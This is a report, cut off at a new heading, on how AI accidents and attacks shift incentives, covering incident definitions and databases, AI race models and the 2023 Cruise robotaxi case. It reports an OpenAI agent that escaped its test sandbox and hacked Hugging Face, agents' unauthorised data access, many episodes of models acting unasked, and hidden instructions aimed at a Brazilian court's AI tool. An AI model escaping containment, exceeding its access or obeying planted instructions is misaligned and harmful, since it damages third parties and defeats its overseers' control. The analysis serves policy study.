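# How AI accidents and malicious attacks change the incentives of governments and companies

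## What counts as a shock and what it can change

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a security test on an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The agent escaped the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models and datasets, according to *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026). By mid-October the European Union's AI Office had sent OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic its first enforcement requests under the EU's AI Act, over breaches by agents, according to *EU's first AI Act case marks a threshold for AI agents* (Linford, 2026).

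The breach is an example of a shock, a sudden event that changes the situation in which governments and companies make decisions. Accidents with AI systems, and attacks that use them, have produced several shocks since March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Shocks matter for policy because they change incentives, meaning whatever makes one course of action more attractive than another to a government or company. Most harm involving AI is far too limited to count as a shock. If a chatbot invents a quotation for a court filing, for example, the lawyer may be fined while the incentives of the chatbot's maker stay the same.

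An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. An accident is an incident that nobody intended. Malicious use means that a person or state uses an AI system with the intent to cause harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Writers on AI risk call an incident a warning shot if it shows a larger danger early enough for people to act, but they disagree about how often people do.

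Official definitions are slightly different. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses "AI incident" only for events that led to actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is a near miss or any other circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. The most serious category is the "AI disaster", which disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. The definitions also include harm caused by developing a system before its release, so they cover the Hugging Face breach.

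### Outside whose choices?

A change is exogenous to an actor when the actor's own choices did not cause it. A company's accident is not exogenous to the company. In the Uber crash, for example, the company's incentives helped cause the accident that later changed them. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) recounts that investigators found the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Early commentary had instead blamed the car's vision system.

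For everyone else, the shock came from outside. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber immediately suspended all its autonomous driving, regulators opened investigations in several states, and the whole sector pulled back. Other developers had no control over Uber's brakes, but they now had to deal with warier regulators. Hugging Face likewise had no say in how OpenAI ran its test. A hazard externality is the part of the danger a company creates that falls on others, and so does not enter the company's own calculation.

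Even for those outside the company at fault, whether an accident is an external shock is a matter of degree. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that a competitive environment often causes what looks like a plain accident, and rivals work in the same environment. If every company trims its testing because the others do, they all helped cause one company's crash. To find out whether an accident made a rival more cautious, a researcher therefore has to rule out that something else, such as a shortage of money, caused both the accident and the caution. Outsiders also react when they learn of an event, and the company at fault often has some control over when that happens.

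For the company whose product the attacker used, malicious use is closer to an outside event than an accident is, but not entirely one, because the company chose which safeguards to build.

Other sudden events also change incentives. A rival's technical advance makes being slow a greater disadvantage, without anybody getting hurt. A recession takes money from many industries at once but reveals nothing new about the dangers of AI. An election can replace the people who decide, usually on a date known in advance. Some events are harder to classify. In early December 2026, fears that AI would break the cryptography behind Bitcoin helped push its price below $50,000, and Google and Mozilla began phasing out a widely used encryption standard after a US intelligence agency warned about AI-driven discoveries. The OECD's *AIM*, which monitors news of AI incidents, lists both as hazards, but its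 entries report no theft or break-in. Investors and browser makers were responding to news of a capability, so these episodes are closer to technical advances than to accidents or attacks.

### Sorting incidents

Incidents differ in whether anyone meant harm, whether the system was still in training or testing or already in public use, and whether they hurt users, third parties or the state. The table gives one case for each combination that has a clear example. All the cases except the Hugging Face breach come from *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a digest of new entries in a public database. Many of these rest on press reports that haven't been tested in court.

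| Stage, and who was harmed | Accident | Malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| Training or testing: users | No clear case | No clear case |
| Training or testing: third parties | OpenAI's agent hacks Hugging Face (July 2026) | No clear case |
| Training or testing: the state | A US Navy unmanned vessel capsizes its support boat during trials (June 2025) | No clear case |
| Public use: users | Discord's automated moderation wrongly bans more than 8,000 users (July 2026) | Attackers take over well-known Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support bot (May 2026) |
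| Public use: third parties | A Hellobike robotaxi hits two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, China (December 2025) | Scammers clone a daughter's voice and defraud her mother with a fake kidnapping call (May 2026) |
| Public use: the state | A South African government white paper contains fictitious references, probably AI-generated (April 2026) | Hidden instructions in a petition to a Brazilian labour court aim to manipulate the AI tool Galileu (May 2026) |

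The top row is empty because a system in testing has hardly any users to hurt. People do attack models in training, but in the best-known case the victim was the developer. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of one of its models. Someone who corrupts training data could also harm the public or a government much later, and investigators would have trouble tracing that harm back to the data.

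It is useful to classify shocks by victim because who is harmed affects who responds. An unhappy user can cancel a subscription, an injured pedestrian who isn't a customer has to go to a court or a regulator, and a state that suffers harm can change the law.

The line between accident and attack is the least clear of the three. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied more than 200 incidents and then checked her classification against a random sample of 200. Her intentional harms are systems built to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are failures of the AI, failures of the people supervising it, and "integration harm", which comes from deploying a system in a particular setting even if it works as designed. She treats intent as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle (Uber's disabled brake seems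 to belong there). She counts unclear cases as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. Better security may stop misuse but does nothing about integration harm, so a government that misreads an incident will probably fund the wrong remedy.

### Goals, resources and constraints

A shock can change what an actor wants or fears, what it has available to spend, and what it is allowed to do.

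Goals are the hardest to observe, and outsiders mostly have to infer them from what companies and governments do. Before the 2018 crash, Uber's engineers were afraid of looking worse than their competitors. Afterwards the company stopped all its autonomous driving, which suggests that it had come to fear another death more. The city of Zhuzhou suspended Hellobike's robotaxi service after one of its cars hit two pedestrians. Neither case proves a lasting change in goals, since a company or government may suspend a service only to avoid blame in the days after an accident.

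Resources include money, staff, computing power and public trust. *OpenAI's cleanup signals a shift to outside oversight* (Linford, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI put the cost of reviewing its agents' unauthorised access, a review that spanned 50 petabytes of data, at over $500,000 a day. That comes to more than $15 million a month, which is small next to the cost of training a leading model, but the review also takes staff away from other work. Australia ordered every federal agency to audit its ageing computer systems, which takes staff time across the civil service, including at agencies that no AI agent had accessed.

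Constraints are the laws, licences, contracts and physical limits that rule out some of an actor's options. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, leaves options open but makes them more expensive. A shock can tighten a constraint without any legislature passing anything new. The AI Act was already law before the agents' breaches, which gave officials an occasion to use it. The AI Office made requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, both frontier developers (companies that train the most capable models). By early December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to an entry in the OECD monitor.

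Incidents can constrain governments' own use of AI too. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) counts the pushback against a discriminatory algorithm for sorting UK visa applications among the incidents that shifted AI policy. The Home Office dropped the algorithm in August 2020 while facing a legal challenge over alleged discrimination.

Governments also need to be able to identify whom they are constraining. Abraham and colleagues contrast Uber, which ran an identifiable fleet under government permits, with the makers of deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images, video or audio. Users had copied deepfake software thousands of times before any authority took responsibility for the problem, and no regulator can recall a program from anonymous people around the world. A road death and a wave of faked images may cause the same alarm but leave governments with very different options.

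One event usually changes more than one of the three, and the effects can work against each other. A breach may frighten a government into wanting stricter rules but leave it with fewer people to enforce them, because they are busy auditing old servers. The effect on a company depends heavily on what its rivals do, since a company that pauses loses more ground in a close race.

### Focusing events and policy windows

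Two older theories from political science describe how an event leads to a new rule. John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). The book describes three largely independent streams: problems that people want solved; proposals that specialists have been refining, often for years; and politics, which covers elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. A new rule can pass during a policy window, a short period when the three coincide. People who already have a proposal, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, wait for a problem they can attach it to, so the solution is often older than the problem. The window closes when attention moves on or officials feel they have dealt with the matter. Kingdon thought a crisis was usually not enough by itself. In his account, it mostly strengthens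 an existing worry or serves as an early warning that later evidence has to confirm.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm, to a definable place or group, and that the public and policy makers learn of at virtually the same time. This simultaneous discovery gives outside groups an opening, because officials and companies have had no time to prepare an account that plays the event down. The effect depends on who is organised to use that opening. A community of engineers and scientists pressed for better preparation for earthquakes, but the equivalent community for hurricanes was much weaker. In 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska, the US Congress passed an oil pollution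 law that ended more than a decade of deadlock over liability for spills.

Some AI incidents fit this definition better than others. A robotaxi that injures someone in a city street fits it well. When a company's own agents break into someone else's systems, the company may know well before the public does, and that head start does not fit Birkland's definition. Voice-cloning scams are neither rare nor sudden, and any single one is small. Stix and Maas nevertheless conclude that "high-impact shocks" have played a key role in AI policy. Besides the visa algorithm, they cite an act on the use of AI in job interviews and a Californian law that makes bots identify themselves. They state the link without testing it, so their examples illustrate the idea more than they support it. Their paper also describes a slower kind of window, in which AI policy is still flexible because the field is young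 but will become harder to change as public perceptions and commercial interests settle.

### What the incident databases count

Most research on AI incidents uses two public records. The first is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project running since November 2020. It collects press reports and other submissions, and editors decide what to include. *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* describes the project's subject as harms and near harms. The highest entry number there in late September 2026 was 1697, which is only roughly the total number of entries. Hoffmann points out that one entry can also cover many separate harms.

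The OECD's monitor is far larger and almost fully automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then label the events that involve AI as incidents, hazards or unrelated, first from a summary and then from the articles themselves, and another model writes the description. The monitor listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards when the newest entries on the OECD page dated from mid-September 2026, and about 19,660 in early December, an increase of some 33 a day. The methodology page gives two averages, 10 and 30 a day, and the recent growth fits the higher one.

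A good part of that total consists of statements and plans. The hazards listed for early December include a speech by the head of MI6, a warning about extinction from an investor in Anthropic, and Tesla's plans for self-driving cars. The labels are also inconsistent. In Taiwan, bank staff and police stopped an 81-year-old man from paying a scammer who had sent him AI-generated photos. This near miss is a hazard under Perset and Aranda's definitions, but the monitor files it as an incident. The OECD says that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to be listed as a separate event. This inflates the count for the stories that stay in the news longest.

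Even a perfectly labelled list of press reports could not measure how often AI causes harm. Let E stand for the amount of use (miles driven, say, or conversations held), h for the harmful events per unit of use, and p for the chance that a harmful event gets into the press. The number of reported incidents R is then

R = E × h × p.

A regulator wants to know how often each use of an AI system causes harm, but incident databases only count reported incidents. If that count doubles, the technology may have become twice as dangerous, twice as many people may be using it, or journalists may be reporting twice the share of incidents.

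Abraham and colleagues could check how much this matters for self-driving cars because California makes companies that test them report every collision and the total miles driven. They compared those reports with the AI Incident Database's entries on self-driving cars from January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation between the two was only 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match. The database recorded at most four incidents in any month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. Allowing for reporting delays raised the correlation only to 0.199. The number of incidents in the database stayed flat over the period, and the rate per million miles drifted downwards, though that decline could be due to chance. Self-driving cars are a favourable case because companies report the miles driven, whereas nobody publishes a comparable figure for harmful chatbot conversations.

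The distortion comes from the people who file reports as well as from the press's habits. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that in May 2024 four named people had submitted about half of the AI Incident Database's 657 incidents, and that the leading sources were American and British news outlets. The 148 entries added between May and July 2026 include a large group from Kosovo because Atherton, who edits the database's roundups, came across reports of faked election videos and then searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

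The OECD's own figures give some reason to distrust the rising totals. Its monitor page says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, while a talk by the OECD team calls the share stable. Either way, much of the growth in the count comes from growth in news about AI. Attention also shifts between subjects. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some gain share of coverage while others lose it. Narrower lists also depend on what gets reported. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a tracker of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI, had 80 cases for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to mid-November. It notes that these numbers show what people noticed and wrote up. Only 57 of its 289 cases since 2023 have two or more independent publishers as sources.

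A September 2026 report by the news site Axios made it slightly clearer how many AI incidents had gone unreported. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the report, which said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had behaved in ways nobody had asked for. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026), citing the same report, adds that most of these were not known to have caused harm in the real world. Many may be near misses, and some may be trivial. Still, the number is well over ten times the AI Incident Database's whole collection since 2020, and before Axios published it, it could have influenced only governments and customers who already knew of it. Press-based lists are therefore a better guide to which events could have acted as shocks than to how dangerous AI systems are.

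## How an accident changes the choices of rivals in a race

When one AI company has an accident, its rivals learn that their own products may be more dangerous than they had assumed. They may also expect their own accident to harm their business more, because regulators, courts and customers are now paying attention. Both are reasons to slow down. But a company that slows down can still lose customers to one that doesn't, and the accident may not have changed that.

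### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company can release a new AI model now and earn $100 million, or test it for some months first and earn $80 million. An accident would cost the company $300 million, and testing cuts the chance of one from 5% to 1%. Testing therefore reduces the expected loss from an accident by $12 million (4% of $300 million), but it also reduces earnings by $20 million, so the company releases the model now.

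Then a rival has an accident. The company now puts its own risk at 10% without the tests and 2% with them, and it expects to lose 500 if something goes wrong. Testing would therefore reduce its expected loss by 8% of 500, or 40. That is more than 20, so the company tests first.

The example so far has assumed that rivals do not take advantage of a delay. Suppose instead that one of them would use it to take the lead, so the company would lose 45 by delaying. The company releases the model anyway, even though it is more worried than it was before the accident. If a rule makes every company delay, none of them loses its place in the race, and the company loses only 5 by delaying.

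| Situation | Cost of delay | Expected loss avoided | Better choice for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rival's accident | 20 | 4% × 300 = 12 | Release |
| After it, if rivals stand still | 20 | 8% × 500 = 40 | Delay |
| After it, if a rival would take the lead | 45 | 8% × 500 = 40 | Release |
| After it, if a rule binds everyone | 5 | 8% × 500 = 40 | Delay |

Even before the accident, the company would have been better off delaying under a common rule, since 12 is also more than 5, but it could not impose such a rule alone. An accident may matter less for what it teaches companies than for opening a policy window in which a government can pass a rule that many of them would have accepted earlier.

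The example also leaves out losses to outsiders. If an accident would cost them another 250, delay would have avoided an expected loss of 22 in the first row (4% of 550), which is more than the delay would have cost. The company would still have released, because outsiders would have borne 10 of that 22.

### How far one accident should move an estimate

The more releases a company's estimate of accident risk is based on, the less a new accident should change it. Suppose there has been 1 accident in 100 comparable releases, so the company puts the risk at 1%. If there is one accident in the next 20 releases, the estimate rises to 2 in 120, or about 1.7%. If the original 1% had been based on 10 accidents in 1,000 releases, the same news would have raised it only to 11 in 1,020, or about 1.1%.

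One accident can double a company's estimate of the risk from 5% to 10%, as in the invented example, only if the company has few past releases to judge from. If one of 20 releases caused an accident and the next release causes another, the rate rises from 5% to 9.5% (2 in 21). Such short records are normal in AI because each new model differs from the last. A large revision after one accident therefore need not be an overreaction, unless the company forgets to count the releases that went well.

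The longer a technology goes without a disaster, the less likely people think one is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models this in an economy that can switch, one sector at a time, to a more productive technology that may turn out to be disastrous. In the main illustration, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By the paper's formula, the probability falls to about 13% after ten years without a disaster. If the disaster does come, half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back. The best policy is therefore to adopt it gradually, over about 40 years in one version of the model. In a version where the technology improves faster, adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more capable technology also does more damage. Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt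 it too soon.

In this model, a disaster settles the question for everybody, but people can argue for years about what a real accident showed. A lack of bad news is also good evidence of safety only if outsiders would have heard about trouble. Axios reported on unpublicised episodes in September 2026, so anyone who had taken the earlier lack of news as a sign of safety was probably too confident.

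In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans disputes the case for delay. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate however widely it uses the technology. Gans argues that if regulators learn mainly from real use, faster adoption is generally better, because harms come to light sooner and people can react to them. Whether delay helps depends on whether regulators can learn about a harm while they wait, which probably differs between harms. Testing can reveal that a model is good at hacking, but it is much harder to find out in a laboratory how years of conversation with a chatbot affect teenagers.

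### Teams that cut corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and widely used model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

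A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, then with *n* teams each one chooses

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

up to the maximum of 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger completely. A higher μ also helps, since it means that skill counts for more in the race and cutting corners for less.

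Surprisingly, a disaster can become more likely when every team knows every other team's capability. The leader then only has to worry about the runner-up, and it sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*. The smaller its lead, the less safety it chooses. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%.

The disaster in this model ends the game, so no team can react to it. A smaller accident could still change the model's inputs. If it made companies fear a disaster more relative to losing, *e* would fall and everyone would take more care. If the investigation revealed how close the competitors were to each other, the race could become more dangerous.

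*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a promise by all teams to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Sharing the prize makes losing less bad, which has the same effect as lower enmity. By the paper's formula, if two fully hostile teams who know each other's capabilities pledge half the prize to causes that both value as much as their own profits, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to about 42%. This suggests that a shock can also slow a race by shrinking the prize, for example if governments look likely to tax or take over the winner.

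### Shared danger and the prize for coming first

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides the pressure to race into two parts and quantifies each. In his model, three companies decide what share of their computing power to use to make their models more capable. The race covers what he calls the takeoff period, from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Moving more slowly gives safety research time to catch up, and a catastrophe at any one company wipes out the value of all three.

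Companies feel pressure to move fast partly because of the hazard externality. With three companies, each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. They also compete for a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a company's odds of winning it. In Gan's baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

To see how these combine, take a company considering one more month of delay. The month removes some danger, and the company has to decide whether that is enough to make up for arriving later. Gan calculates the smallest reduction in danger that would persuade a racing company:

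*N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate (the cost of receiving profits a month later), κ measures how strongly the contest rewards arriving early, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the total is about 8.3% a month. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points of that, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. If one rule set the speed for all three companies, any month of delay that reduced the danger by more than 0.25% would be worth taking, because one of them would win the prize at any speed and they would count all of the danger.

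| In Gan's baseline | Share of computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company slows to the common-rule share and two race | 0.06% and 35% | 69 months for the slow company, about 20 for its rivals | 57% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
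| Common rule without a time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If one company alone slows down as far as the common rule would require, its two rivals keep spending 35% of their computing power on capability, and the industry gets only 27% of the risk reduction that the rule would bring. That company would also gain by speeding up again, so a voluntary promise to slow down would not last.

Gan states that the inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability. The race's 18 months is therefore an assumption, while the 69 months is the model's result, and an extreme one. A company that spends 0.06% of its computing power on capability has nearly stopped, and it arrives after 69 months only because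 its computing power doubles every six months. The common rule is the best one for the companies, not for society, because the model leaves out the benefits to customers and the harm to the public.

The contest's share of the extra risk is less certain than the direction of the result. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39%. If the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the figures are 69% and 20%. If that risk is below about 12%, no strength of contest reproduces the racing speed that Gan assumed, because discounting and the externality alone push companies to go faster. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, but these are for the risk in general, not for a race at full speed.

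The externality also arises outside Gan's set-up. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, cites the attack on Hugging Face as an example of one company's agents imposing costs on others. In his model, investors in AI capacity allow for their exposure to a loss that hits everyone, but they assume they can't affect its probability. They therefore build too much capacity in an economy with one sector. In a case with two sectors, he shows that they can build too little in one of them, so the externality is not always an argument for less investment.

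Gan applies his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up as before, but it could make the race safer. If every company raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. But the companies would also raise their spending on capability from 50% to 75%, which would offset part of the safety gain. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

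In this calculation, an accident makes a month of delay look more valuable, while the reduction in danger that a racing company demands stays the same. Gan doesn't model a shock, but his figures suggest how large one would have to be. At racing speed, a month of delay reduces the danger by 1.7% if the risk of catastrophe is 25%, and by 8.3% if it is 75%. Companies racing on the lower estimate would therefore slow down a great deal, even without a rule, if something persuaded them of the higher one, but a single robotaxi crash won't do that.

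### When danger alone can stop a race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines the same possibility directly. At every moment, two companies choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. There is no risk as long as the more advanced company stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once it goes further, both companies face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. "Pacing" here means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

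The outcome depends on the hazard rate, which is roughly the chance of disaster per unit of time once development is ahead of safety. It also helps to define three quantities: α is the rate at which a company's profits grow with its own capability, β is the rate at which they shrink as its rival's capability grows, and *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed.

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies race. The extra growth from racing is worth the danger even to both of them together.
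- If it lies between that and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing can last. The two would be better off pacing, but neither gains by slowing down while the other races.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, permanent racing is no longer stable. Even against a rival that never slows, a company gains by easing off for a while.

In one of the paper's examples, with α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the hazard is 0.9, which falls between the boundaries of 0.5 and 1. A company slightly ahead of a rival that always races would lose about 1.5% of its value by pacing until the rival caught up. This loss is small but enough to keep the race going. In this middle range, companies that agree about the danger may still race because each expects the other to. An accident that they all see at once could change those expectations as well as their estimates of the danger, which might explain a joint slowdown after an event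 that taught experts little.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If companies see each other's new models only at release, a company that cheats can build up a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing then survives only if this delay is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but in their model teams choose a safety level once, so they can use information only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can watch each other and punish a breach, which is closer to how AI developers compete. So if an investigation after an accident forces companies to disclose more about their unreleased models, the disclosure may restrain them more than the fear the accident caused.

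Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, found a similar middle range with a different method, by simulating developers who copy whatever strategy is doing well. If cutting corners makes development *s* times as fast, then in a short race everyone is better off developing safely once the probability of a disaster for a careless developer exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. But careful developers only take over once it exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). With a speed gain of 50%, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. A safety rule helps between them, since it does more harm than good below 33% and is unnecessary above 78%.

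Suppose an accident raises the estimated probability in that simulation from 30% to 60%. Developers carry on as before, but a rule that would have been a mistake is now worth having. Similarly, in the invented example, a company facing a rival ready to take the lead releases whether delay is worth 12 or 40. What companies do after an accident can therefore understate its importance.

### Shocks that backfire

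A government that responds to an accident with a weak rule can make AI products less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer of a general-purpose AI model and the companies that adapt it for particular uses, such as medical screening. If the law sets a minimum safety level only for the adapting companies, the developer can do less safety work, knowing that those companies will have to make up the difference. In one numerical example with three adapting companies, such a rule lowered total safety and the safety of two of the three products. Adding a minimum for the developer removed the effect, because each side could then count on the other's share of the work. After an accident, the obvious target for a new rule is the company that dealt with the victim, which is often not the company that trained the model.

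*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) does not find this effect. In Tsoy's model, the adapting companies compete with one another and bargain with the developer over fees, and a minimum safety level for either side raises investment in safety. He attributes the difference to the simpler assumptions Laufer and colleagues make about costs and competition. He also finds that strict rules cut profits and could drive the developer out of the market. His results cover everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, not catastrophes.

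Fear of liability can also reduce innovation overall, including work that would have made products safer. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

Governments may react to danger in the opposite way from companies. A cyberattack carried out with AI shows that AI is dangerous but also that it works as a weapon, so a government that fears its rivals may want the same capability sooner. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), describes how American physicists worried in 1942 that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The United States went ahead, partly because it feared that Nazi Germany was building its own bomb.

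In one model, two states can either wait until they understand a technology or use it early and risk a disaster that harms both. A state waits if it is far behind or if its rival is only moderately hostile. The most dangerous state is one that is behind a bitter enemy but close enough to win by using the technology early. Making the technology safer can also backfire, because states may respond by using a more powerful version of it. An AI attack could therefore lead some governments to restrain their companies and others to hurry, and a government might well do both at once.

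### What the cases can test

These models are based on assumptions about companies and states, not on observations of how either behaved after accidents. Their predictions could still be tested against real cases.

| If the models are right | Evidence against |
|---|---|
| A company in a close race seldom slows down alone for long | A leading developer holds back for many months while its rivals keep releasing |
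| An accident that threatens the whole industry's profits makes rivals more careful than one that costs only the company at fault | Rivals react equally to both, or only to their own losses |
| The first accident of a kind changes behaviour more than later ones of the same size | Reactions stay as strong with each repetition |
| Audits that leave speed free do not slow the release of new models | Releases become less frequent after audits begin, with no other obvious cause |
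| A rule that covers only the companies adapting a model reduces the developer's own safety work | The developer's safety work holds steady or grows, as Tsoy expects |
| Attacks that display a useful capability lead governments to acquire it as well as restrict it | Governments respond only with restrictions |

When a company suspends its work in the first few weeks after an accident, as Uber did, outsiders can't tell whether it has changed its estimate of the danger or merely fears the regulator. The difference should appear once public attention has moved on, because a company that feared only the regulator can then go back to its old pace, while one that changed its estimate still has a reason to be careful.

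## The Cruise robotaxi accident of 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Its operator, Cruise, lost its permits to run driverless cars in California 22 days later. In December 2024, Cruise's majority owner, General Motors (GM), stopped funding robotaxis. The case is unusually well documented because Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Cruise published the firm's report with a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy (Cruise, 2024).

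### The collision

At about 9:29 p.m. a woman crossed 5th Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal and paused in the road. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour without braking, and the impact threw her into the next lane, in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds later, when it had only just begun to brake and had slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 miles per hour. The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver in the Cruise car's place would probably have hit her too.

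After running over the woman, the car stopped for less than a tenth of a second and then drove on with her underneath, which a human driver would probably not have done. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected only her raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and registered a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the response to a side collision was to pull over, out of the traffic. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from registering this. The car reached 7.7 miles per hour before the software registered a mismatch in its wheel speeds as a fault and brought it to a final stop.

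The Nissan was an outside event that Cruise could not have prevented. The dragging came from Cruise's own software and map.

### What Cruise told regulators

That night Cruise's leaders focused on correcting news stories that blamed their car for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted in the company's chat that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise began briefing officials later that morning.

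Those officials included the mayor's office, the federal road safety regulator NHTSA, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving cars. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but a poor internet connection probably disrupted it. The staff didn't mention the dragging aloud because they planned to let the "video speak for itself" and wait for questions. The only officials who asked about the car's second movement were from the city's transport, police and fire departments, who saw the video without interruptions and had Cruise replay it several times. Journalists saw a shorter clip that ended before the Cruise car touched the woman.

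The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives a harsher account. It says that the footage the DMV saw ended at the car's first stop, and that the DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators and could not establish for certain which video the DMV had seen.

A federal order required companies to report such a crash within one day and to describe what happened before, during and after it. Cruise left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day written reports and included it only in the 30-day report. Technical trouble can't explain these omissions. Cruise had given a paralegal the main responsibility for preparing the reports.

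The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (US Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Companies sometimes admit to charges to avoid a trial, but the admission is still a good reason not to rely on the firm's more lenient finding, at least for the written reports.

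### Losing a licence in three weeks

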